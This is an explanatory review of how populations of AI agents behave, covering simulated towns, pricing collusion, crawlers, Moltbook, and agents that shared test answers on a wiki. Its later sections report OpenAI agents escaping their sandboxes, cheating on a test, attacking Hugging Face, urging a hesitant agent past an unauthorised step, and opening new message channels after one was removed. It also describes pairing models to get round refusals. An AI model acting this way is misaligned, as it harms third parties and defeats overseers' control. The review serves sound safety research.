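| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The rise in violations by Claude agents comes from a single quarrel. A Gemini agent called Flora twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The threat and the thefts were the only violations by either Claude agent in the mixed town, and the threat should not count under the paper's definition, which covers only punches, thefts and arson.

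Kade broke no rules in the Claude town, but it took only 1,826 actions there, compared with 4,122 in the mixed town. At its mixed-town violation rate, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of breaking no rules in that many actions. More importantly, nobody in the Claude town burned down its home, so it may have been just as ready to retaliate there as in the mixed town but had no reason to.

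The tenfold drop for Grok is harder to dismiss, but it rests on three agents, one of which committed nine of their ten violations. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to a law-abiding majority that restrained the Grok agents, but they also describe the Claude agents as surrounded by "a high-violation majority". In fact, Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and the other eight agents committed the remaining 21. Grok agents may also have fought less because they had fewer other Grok agents to feud with. The figures are not enough to distinguish this from an effect of norms.

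Agents running the same model could also behave very differently in the same group. Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed only three violations, although its role description included instructions to create conflict and suggested "physical confrontations".

Other parts of the setup also encouraged agents to break the rules. All agents had a need for influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to meet it, but also said that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime but told agents to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some models may have taken this as an invitation to act out a drama. The violation rates therefore show how models handled mixed messages in this town, and are a poor guide to how violent or dishonest they would be in ordinary work.

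Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the same broad outcomes, but the paper gives figures for only one run of each town. Because the ten agents constantly react to one another, they are also closer to one observation than to ten independent ones. The researchers accept that their results illustrate what can happen and do not establish causes.

Emergence AI built the town, ran the study and assessed the outcomes itself. It has released the prompts and logs, so others can check its work. Some checking is needed because the paper gives Flora's arson count as 28 in one place and 56 in another. The study did not use any developer's most capable model, and newer models have since come out.

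### Scarcity, company and shared records

The effect of scarcity seems to depend on whether cooperation can relieve it. In Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials, there was no food to find, so cooperation could not save either agent, and agents running some models killed the other. In TerraLingua's standard version, food was scarce but could be found, and agents told one another where to find it. These groups were less aggressive than those in the version with plentiful food. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models and prompts, and TerraLingua's well-fed agents also had longer memories.

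Plentiful food did not help TerraLingua's populations last longer. Among populations whose agents had the longer memory, those with plentiful food died out sooner than those with scarce food.

An agent's companions affect what it has to react to, and therefore which of its habits show. Kade's thefts are an example. But the two Claude agents in the mixed town kept up their other pursuits while the buildings around them burned. They wrote research papers that cited each other's work, and one of them, Lovely, published four predictions with probabilities so that it could score them later. Lovely also helped build a brick monument to agents that had died. It would take many more runs to find out whether a mixed population changes an agent's habits or only gives it different reasons to act on them.

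Lasting artefacts seem to help agents cooperate and organise themselves. When Paolo and colleagues made artefacts invisible to agents, altruism fell and aggression rose to 0.12 acts per agent, the highest rate in any version of the simulation. Division of labour became rarer, and the population split into more groups, about 17 on average. Yet these populations lasted the longest, possibly because their agents had less to read and think about at each step.

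Within a group, an artefact reached about 41 per cent of the agents on average, compared with 6 per cent of agents outside it. Treating this difference as evidence that groups had their own culture is partly circular, because the researchers identified the groups from records of who interacted with whom, and gave exchanging an artefact ten times the weight of exchanging a message.

Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes a project by Pal, Wang and Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that focuses on artefacts. Hundreds of language-model agents build a technological society in a world with materials, a fixed set of actions and a deterministic simulator. They coordinate through the lasting artefacts they build, a form of stigmergy. The agents all start out identical, so any later differences between them must come from chance or from what they have encountered.

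Agents do not always use the information they store. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a community of AI agents called the Village, whose members write onboarding guides but don't show them to newcomers. They also record lessons and later have to relearn them, even though they can search the Village's history.

A small change to the instructions can determine whether agents use a shared record. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had tasks that depended on one another and could write to the same storage space, but nobody told them they shared it. Agents running one model coordinated through this space in all 50 simulated worlds. When the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the agents coordinated in only one world out of 50. Two separate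 implementations of the experiment gave the same result.

Najarro and colleagues argue that a result from a simulated world is evidence of a general phenomenon only if it still holds when incidental details of the set-up change. The remark about a simulation game and the instruction to check the workspace are both such details, and each changed what some agents did. Masumori and Ikegami's study, TerraLingua and Emergence World have not yet shown that their main findings would hold across many different prompts.

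## What have populations of agents done outside the laboratory?

Companies have let programs set prices and trade shares for years, so markets provide the longest record of artificial agents interacting without a common manager. Nobody can rerun a real market under slightly different conditions, and outsiders rarely know what rules the programs follow. Economists therefore tend to study simple agents in simulated markets, then look for similar patterns in real prices.

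### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Two shops that sell the same product face a social dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn less once both have cut their prices. Sellers can avoid this by forming a cartel and agreeing to keep prices high, but this is usually illegal. Pricing programs may be able to keep prices high without exchanging messages, if each responds to a price cut with one of its own.

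Suppose that *n* firms share a weekly profit of 10 at a high price. A firm that undercuts the others takes almost all of it for one week, after which the others cut their prices too and nobody earns anything. Let δ be how much a firm values next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

(10/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (10/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ 10

or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, but ten need 0.9. The threat of punishment can keep prices high among patient firms, but it works less well as their number grows.

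In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs would learn such punishment on their own. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. They received only recent prices and their own profits. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, though usually less than a monopolist would.

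The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to near their old level. This punishment usually made the first cut unprofitable. *Institutional AI* describes the same loop of monitoring and retaliation in the early history of automated pricing.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that in areas with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the theory, because one program cannot keep prices up alone. But the economists who studied the stations had to infer when each station adopted the software from sudden changes in its pricing, and higher margins do not show how the programs kept prices up.

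It is unclear how often pricing programs collude outside the laboratory. Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take centuries at one price change a day. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, prices can also depend on whether a program learns only from the prices it has charged or also from what other prices would have earned. Most research covers markets with two firms, and laboratory experiments confirm that collusion is harder with more firms.

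High prices may also have other causes. A program that stops experimenting too early can settle on a high price by mistake. Prices can rise for all sellers when one seller can change its prices faster than the others, because the slower sellers know it will quickly match any cut.

Language models don't have to learn pricing from scratch. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, though nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went.

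Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models each sold several products and came to specialise in different ones without communicating. It also reports that platforms and sellers can separately learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so that consumers lose out.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when some firms are less patient than others, because the least patient firm has the most to gain from undercutting. Experiments with copies of one model may therefore exaggerate the risk of collusion in a market where firms use different agents with different instructions.

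### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. The US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September.

According to the regulators, the crash began when an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts. The traders did not want to hold the contracts for long, so they soon began selling them on, often to one another.

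This trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. If traders pass 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 10,000 to the volume, and a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume sells another 900. But such volume doesn't mean that anyone wants to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

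As prices fell, many other traders withdrew, which left fewer buyers and made prices fall further. The exchange's safety system then stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices began to recover. Meanwhile, some individual shares traded for as little as a cent.

Critics doubted that the large sale was the main cause. The exchange's owner, CME Group, replied that the order made up less than 9 per cent of trading volume while it was being filled, and that over half of it went through while prices were rising. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading in their usual way. In 2015, American prosecutors also blamed a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing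 such orders, but his plea does not establish how much the orders contributed to the crash.

These accounts differ mainly about what started the fall and how much each trader added to it. The selling program would probably have passed a test in a calm market, because trading volume is a reasonable guide to how much selling a market can absorb until other programs start generating that volume.

### Crawlers that overload websites

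A web crawler is a program that visits and copies web pages, for uses such as running a search engine or training a language model. Many AI companies now want the same pages, and each sends its own crawler. A website's capacity is a shared resource that refills every second, as in the overload games, but a crawler's operator usually has little reason to limit its requests for the sake of other visitors.

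Crawlers can overload a site even if each one limits its request rate. For example, if a site can answer ten requests a second and 20 crawlers each send one a second, the site receives twice as many requests as it can answer.

In 2025, the GLAM-E Lab surveyed 43 museums, libraries, archives and similar institutions about their online collections. Of these, 39 reported a recent increase in traffic, which most attributed at least partly to AI crawlers. Some noticed the crawlers only when their sites went down. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported the same year that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of its page views but 65 per cent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. Crawlers read many obscure pages that people rarely open, which Wikimedia cannot serve from the copies it keeps of popular pages.

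A single company's crawler can overload a website without competition from others. In January 2025, the seven-person company Triplegangers blamed OpenAI's crawler alone for crashing its website. When several crawlers arrive at once, it is hard to tell whether they belong to one company or many, because some hide their identity. The evidence that crawlers overload sites is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition between companies is the cause.

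### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in communities devoted to particular topics, comment on posts and vote them up or down. People set up the agents, mostly with the open-source program OpenClaw, but are then supposed only to watch. Moltbook attracted worldwide attention when agents appeared to found a religion and discuss their own consciousness.

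The largest dataset, from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), covers Moltbook's first eight months and contains about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

Moltbook claimed over 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. Spam also inflates the number of comments. De Marzo and colleagues left out 0.8 per cent of the posts because bots had flooded them, and these posts had about ten million comments, roughly half of those collected.

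In several respects, the remaining activity resembles that of people:

| Measure | Moltbook | People on Reddit or Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | A few posts attract a very large number | Similar, but very large discussions are less rare |
| Rate of new comments as a post ages | Falls roughly in proportion to 1/age | Similar |
| Direct replies as a discussion grows | Grow in proportion to all comments | Similar |
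| Upvotes as a discussion grows | Grow more slowly than comments | Grow in proportion to comments |

On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Upvotes on Moltbook grow as the number of comments to the power of 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes, the author's popularity and the age of the post did not explain the difference.

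Some of the similarities between people and agents may have different causes. In both groups, for a given number of comments, wider discussions tend to be shallower. On Moltbook this happens because the longest chain of replies in a large discussion typically has three levels, however many comments the discussion attracts. The analysis of structure and timing leaves out posts with 100 comments or more, which make up 0.49 per cent of posts but hold about 62 per cent of comments.

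### Do the agents influence one another?

The naming-game experiments showed that agents can form conventions when they have a reason to match each other. Nobody rewards agents for matching on Moltbook, but *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still found signs of shared norms in the platform's first month. The researchers sorted posts from 189 communities into groups of similar posts and used a language model to judge whether each group followed a clear norm. At least one group did in 130 of the communities.

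Agents also objected to unwelcome posts. More than half of all posts in the dataset were commands for a token-trading scheme, and on 9 February these made up 96 per cent of the day's posts. Of 886 posts that discussed the scheme in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 complained about it. These complaints are better evidence of a norm than similar wording, which could come from agents running the same model or following the same template.

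Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. But if agents' most upvoted posts tend to come early, when more agents are around to vote, most of their posts will come later even if votes don't affect how much they post.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether votes change what agents write. They split each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether the next batch was more like the current batch's most upvoted posts and less like its least upvoted ones. The results were almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random. After agents commented on a post, their own posts also did not become measurably more similar to it.

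These results can both be true, because an agent might post more after a success without changing its subject or style. Feng and colleagues report that agents strayed further from their stated interests after their most popular post, but they also found that agents strayed further over time in general, so the votes need not be the reason. Li and colleagues found no lasting leaders either. A few agents attracted unusual amounts of attention on any given day, but they were not the same agents from one day to the next.

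Most exchanges were also very short. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined 1.3 million posts from a 40-day period. In 91.4 per cent of the threads with comments, the post's author never commented. In 85.6 per cent, no comment received a reply. When one agent commented on another's post, the other interacted in return 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on platforms used by people.

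The way agents take part in Moltbook partly explains their behaviour. An OpenClaw agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared old versions of the site's instructions and found that limits on posting changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

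Moltbook is less decentralised than it looks, because whoever edits the checklist can change what thousands of agents do. The checklist may also explain why agents upvote so little, but not why upvotes don't keep pace with the size of discussions. A general reluctance to vote would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in discussions of every size.

### Which posts came from people?

People can tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw in the early weeks also let outsiders post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to separate human influence from autonomous activity using the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and prompts from a person will interrupt that rhythm.

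Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. The two agents below both average one post every four hours:

| Gaps between posts (hours) | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 1, 1, 1, 13 | 5.2 | 1.30 |

Li classed agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times in the first two weeks, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were influenced by people, and the rest were unclear. The remaining agents, 82 per cent of the total, had posted too little to classify.

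Li then traced six well-known themes back to the first agents that posted about them. None of these agents was clearly autonomous. The first posts about consciousness, cryptocurrency and the crustacean-themed religion "Crustafarianism" came from agents that posted at irregular intervals. Moltbook's instructions suggested the phrase "your human", which explains why so many agents wrote about "my human". The evidence on secret languages was mixed.

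The first agent to post a manifesto against humanity also had mixed timing. Li attributes the theme to people because its share of posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent after Moltbook shut down for a few days and owners had to reconnect their agents. But interest in any topic fades quickly on Moltbook, so the drop could have happened without human involvement.

The shutdown was also Li's main test of the timing method, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. According to one passage, agents under human influence returned first, making up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours. According to another, agents on a regular schedule resumed before people came back.

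Irregular timing does not necessarily mean that a person was involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents had irregular timing, but they took this as a sign of automation because these agents often acted in bursts less than a second apart. Li's measure would make a script that posts in bursts look human-influenced. Li's percentages are therefore unreliable, but Li's paper still gives good reason not to treat the viral posts as evidence of what agents do by themselves.

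Some of the activity clearly had little to do with social behaviour among agents. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, almost all of them on a single day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that a script was running all four.

### Agents that shared answers on a wiki

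In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on timed tasks began writing on a few small German wikis. Each agent had to answer a series of questions by looking up public statistics, and kept no memory after its run ended. Agents that had reached the later questions posted their questions and answers, and others at an earlier stage of the same task used these notes.

Sydney Von Arx and three other independent researchers documented the episode with the wiki operator's help and published the record on 4 September. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that they had seen only what the agents wrote in public, not their private reasoning. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and described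 it as misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions.

The agents coordinated by stigmergy, responding to traces others had left in a shared environment, as termites and human wiki editors do. The record preserves what each agent could see before it wrote. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used it to study how agents chose a page, a name and how to word their notes. Their study covered 1,201 usernames under which agents had written on pages about the tasks.

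The wiki had no index, only a list of the latest edits. When agents added to an existing page that was new to them, the page was among the last 100 edits 89 per cent of the time. A page that made up a fifth of those edits had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen. A page's earlier popularity mattered much less. Agents similarly reused pieces of recent usernames, such as "Scout" and "Helper", in their own.

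For wording, De Marzo and colleagues compared 17 pairs of alternatives, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, the next agent uses A with probability

*P* = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

μ_A is how often agents use A when they see only B, and μ_B is how often they use B when they see only A. For terms invented on the wiki, the two rates add up to about 0.09 on average. If they are equal and 60 per cent of the uses on a page are A, the next agent picks A about 59 per cent of the time.

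The wiki agents copied the majority without amplifying it, unlike the laboratory groups that reached complete agreement. They also followed the page they were on more than the rest of the wiki, so the pages developed different habits and the population never settled on one.

Copying also produced a few very busy pages. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that create a new page 26 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the last 100 edits at random. The simulation came close to the real distribution of agents per page, although its agents did not take a page's usefulness into account. A similar pattern in comments on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that its agents judge posts as people do.

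The study cannot fully separate copying from other causes of similarity. Agents on the same page often had the same task and ran at about the same time, so they might have chosen similar words anyway. That explanation is much less plausible for terms invented on the wiki, which an agent would be unlikely to use without having seen them. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes on such a page early could steer the agents that follow, but nobody has tested this by adding text to a page and observing whether it affects later agents.

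### The Hugging Face incident

A month later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated in a much more harmful way. During tests of their hacking abilities, they broke out of their isolated environments and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

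OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but they used a shared internal service as a message board. According to OpenAI, this kind of communication often began when one agent left a note for itself and another found it. The company thinks the habit came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Earlier that month, heavy use by agents had overloaded the service and made it unavailable to all of them.

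*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

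The agents divided up the work without being told to. Some looked for weaknesses while others handled communication, and one with an unusually large computing budget directed much of the research into cheating. They also interfered with one another's work. One agent complained on the board that another's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

The effort continued because the agents shared a mistaken belief. Most had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and believed the scoring program would reject that answer. They passed this belief on to one another and spent days looking for a way round the problem. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make the check they expected, so the attack did not improve their scores.

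Agents also adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent stopped after recognising that an action against Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded only that it stopped.

Both accounts rely on records that OpenAI supplied. METR and Redwood analysed about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and their agreement with the company did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. They took no payment and could read the agents' private reasoning, so their evidence about why agents joined in is stronger than any available for Moltbook or the wiki. They found that agents most often joined in to learn how the test's scoring worked.

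## Does making each agent safe make the population safe?

Developers usually test an AI agent by itself, although it will meet other agents once deployed. An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a test can miss. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American traffic rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Either rule works if everybody follows it. On the same road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the problem did not come from a lack of skill, since each model followed the rule it had learned.

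### Three ways to fail and seven risk factors

Hammond and more than 40 co-authors sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the two drivers.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any other. This covers wars, but also overfishing, or AI assistants that reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later.
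- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as pricing programs sometimes do. It could also defeat safety measures in which one AI system supervises another.

They then list seven risk factors, which overlap and can each lead to more than one kind of failure:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may gain by hiding or distorting them | A buyer can't trust what the seller says about a used car, so a sale that would have suited both falls through |
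| Network effects | Errors spread from agent to agent, and agents built on one model share its weaknesses | GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, and its score on questions about the original facts fell from about 96 to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite |
| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of developers and users, favour some traits over others | Agents that developers select for beating rivals may become aggressive or deceptive |
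| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops or sudden shifts | The Flash Crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that can't make binding promises miss good deals, but those that can may also make binding threats | The Soviet Union built a system to launch its nuclear weapons even if its leaders were incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | The group has capabilities or goals that its members lack | A termite colony builds a mound, which no termite could do alone |
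| Multi-agent security | Attackers can divide an attack among many agents, and each agent is also a new target | One doctored image can spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

The list covers ways groups can fail but gives no estimates of how often they will. Some entries are based on real events, while others, especially emergent agency, were largely speculative in early 2025.

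### What counts as a safe agent?

Hammond and colleagues define alignment as making an AI system act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. By this definition, aligned agents can easily do harm together. If two owners face a prisoner's dilemma and each wants the highest payoff for themselves, even perfectly aligned agents will both defect, and each owner will get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both agents cooperated.

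Copies of one model might escape this trap. An agent that faces its own copy could reason that the copy will choose as it does, so cooperating leads to a payoff of 3 and defecting to a payoff of 1. Evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what else will happen, supports this reasoning. Other theories reject it, because choosing to cooperate does not cause the other agent to cooperate.

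A stricter standard would require an agent to avoid harming anyone, whatever its owner wants. Agents that met this standard would not knowingly join an attack, but together they could still cause harm that none of them could foresee. A web crawler, for example, may be unable to tell how many others are visiting the same site.

People can also combine agents to get round each one's limits. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others that used two models. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests, while a Llama 2 model was weaker but had had its safeguards bypassed by the researchers. Each model alone produced vulnerable computer code in less than 3 per cent of attempts. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time, because the stronger model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts and the weaker one did the rest. The weaker model was harmless alone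 only because it lacked skill, so tests that count a model as safe because it cannot do a harmful task by itself can miss this risk.

Baumann and Starnini predicted cascades among a thousand agents from measurements of one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, is therefore too sweeping in concluding that single-agent tests cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. But Baumann and Starnini could make their prediction only because they had measured how the agent reacts to what others do, which most safety tests don't measure.

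### When restraint costs money

A population can also become less safe because its safe agents are at a disadvantage. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear over the radio that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back. The other ten carry on and are the only ones to come home with a catch, so some of the ninety may not turn back next time.

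Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" to mean populations whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even when each agent is aligned. They expect such swarms because a collection of aligned agents may not be aligned as a whole, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents. The harbour story illustrates the second reason.

A short calculation shows how quickly the fleet could change. Suppose that unrestrained boats earn 1.2 times as much as restrained ones, a much smaller advantage than in the story, and that captains copy each strategy in proportion to what it earns in total. The ratio of restrained to unrestrained boats starts at 9 to 1, and after *n* rounds it is

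9 : 1.2^*n*

| Rounds | Restrained boats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 78.3% |
| 10 | 59.2% |
| 12 | 50.2% |
| 13 | 45.7% |
| 20 | 19.0% |

The restrained boats become a minority after 13 rounds. A smaller advantage for the unrestrained boats only delays this. If they earn 1.05 times as much, it takes 46 rounds.

The result depends on four assumptions, and changing any of them can reverse it or stop it part-way:

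- **Nobody punishes the unrestrained boats.** If one in ten gets caught each round and pays a fine of three times a restrained boat's earnings, the average for unrestrained boats falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and they die out instead.
- **The advantage stays the same as more boats take it.** A larger catch might lower the price of fish. If the advantage shrinks steadily and disappears once 40 boats are unrestrained, the fleet settles there, much as Hawks and Doves settle into a stable mixture.
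- **Every captain will copy whatever pays.** If 60 captains would never fish near whales at any price, the restrained share cannot fall below 60 per cent.
- **Both kinds of boat do business on equal terms.** Buyers who refuse fish from unrestrained boats could wipe out the advantage.

Bariach and Law think the first assumption is realistic for AI agents. They expect these agents to meet in places without a harbourmaster, fines or reputations. The third assumption is plausible where users can switch models in minutes. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied one another in a similar way, and the users who wanted collective behaviour ended up in the minority in all but one of the settings shown earlier.

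The share of restrained agents is also only a rough guide to safety. If a single boat can kill the whales, the fleet was already dangerous when 90 per cent of its boats turned back. In Willis and colleagues' common pool game, by contrast, the stock survived when a quarter of the agents extracted intensively.

### Can a group have abilities or goals that no member has?

Emergent agency is the claim that a group of agents can have capabilities or goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues exclude cases that merely add up what the members can do, such as the pairing of Claude with Llama. They attribute a goal to a group only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, one moderation program on a social network might promote posts that keep people reading while another removes posts that users dislike. If together they steadily shifted users' politics, it would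 be useful to describe the group as doing so, though neither program aims to.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The closest case since then is the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents. One set up a message board, and the roughly 1,200 agents that found it exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When the agent that set up the board ran low on its computing budget, it passed its work to a successor. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI: the swarm is here*, adds that when OpenAI removed one channel, the agents created another by using directory names as messages.

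Baronchelli, who also worked on the naming-game experiments, calls this "collective cognition", meaning that the group could remember and use information that no single agent held. He does not suggest that anything was conscious. Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology, compares an agent's written reasoning to a mathematician's scratch paper. If the whole group counts as one thinker, the messages between agents are its scratch paper.

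The evidence for a new capability is fairly strong, though sheer numbers explain part of it. Suppose that each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its isolated environment. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

The message board matters after that because once one agent finds a way out, all the others can use it. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes the agents as pursuing goals they could not have achieved individually. Testing this would require comparing the group with a single agent given the same total computing budget, as Fan and colleagues recommend.

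The evidence for a new *goal* is weak. Baronchelli stresses that the agents were still trying to do well on the test they had been given, with "extreme and destructive literalness". Garicano (2026), in *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, argues that "you cannot align an organization one agent at a time". But he also describes one agent that acted as the boss and assigned tasks to the others. To the extent that it did, the group's direction came from one member, not from the group alone.

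The cooperation was not wholly spontaneous either. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained the main model involved "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration".

In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport warns against inferring intentions from the agents' written reasoning. Models sometimes give plausible reasons that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and they may repeat themes from science fiction. This is a good reason to doubt dramatic quotations about the agents' motives, but the messages, files and break-ins are still evidence of what the group could do.

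### General intelligence as a network

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI might first emerge as a network of agents, each of which falls well short of AGI on its own. They call this "patchwork AGI".

The argument is mainly economic. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper, specialised agents. Common communication standards let these agents find one another and pass on work, so a group can do jobs no member could do alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might search for company filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator assigns the tasks and combines the results.

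Tomašev and colleagues think that a network of agents might eventually become generally capable without a coordinator, as the agents borrow or buy one another's skills. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a much better way to distribute tasks. People might not notice it at first, because nobody would have built the network as a single system.

They propose to recognise patchwork AGI by whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can, across a wide enough range of subjects. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for an economy of AI agents, concedes that its design could not detect such a cluster, because the design monitors only single agents and pairs. The paper also points out that even an AGI that arrived as one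 system would have to deal with other agents, so the problems of governing a population would remain.

No one has observed patchwork AGI, and Tomašev and colleagues say they are writing about future networks. The financial report shows how a division of labour works, but it is one task, and its coordinator's owner could test the whole arrangement. The Hugging Face agents support one step of the argument, since they found one another and divided up work without orders. But they were not the complementary specialists the hypothesis describes, because most of the work came from one model and the agents concentrated on one kind of problem.

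One premise has also weakened. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Single agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A model with fewer gaps in its abilities needs less help from others, so a single system is more likely to reach general intelligence first. The argument from cost still holds, because a business may prefer several cheap specialists to one expensive generalist that could do everything.

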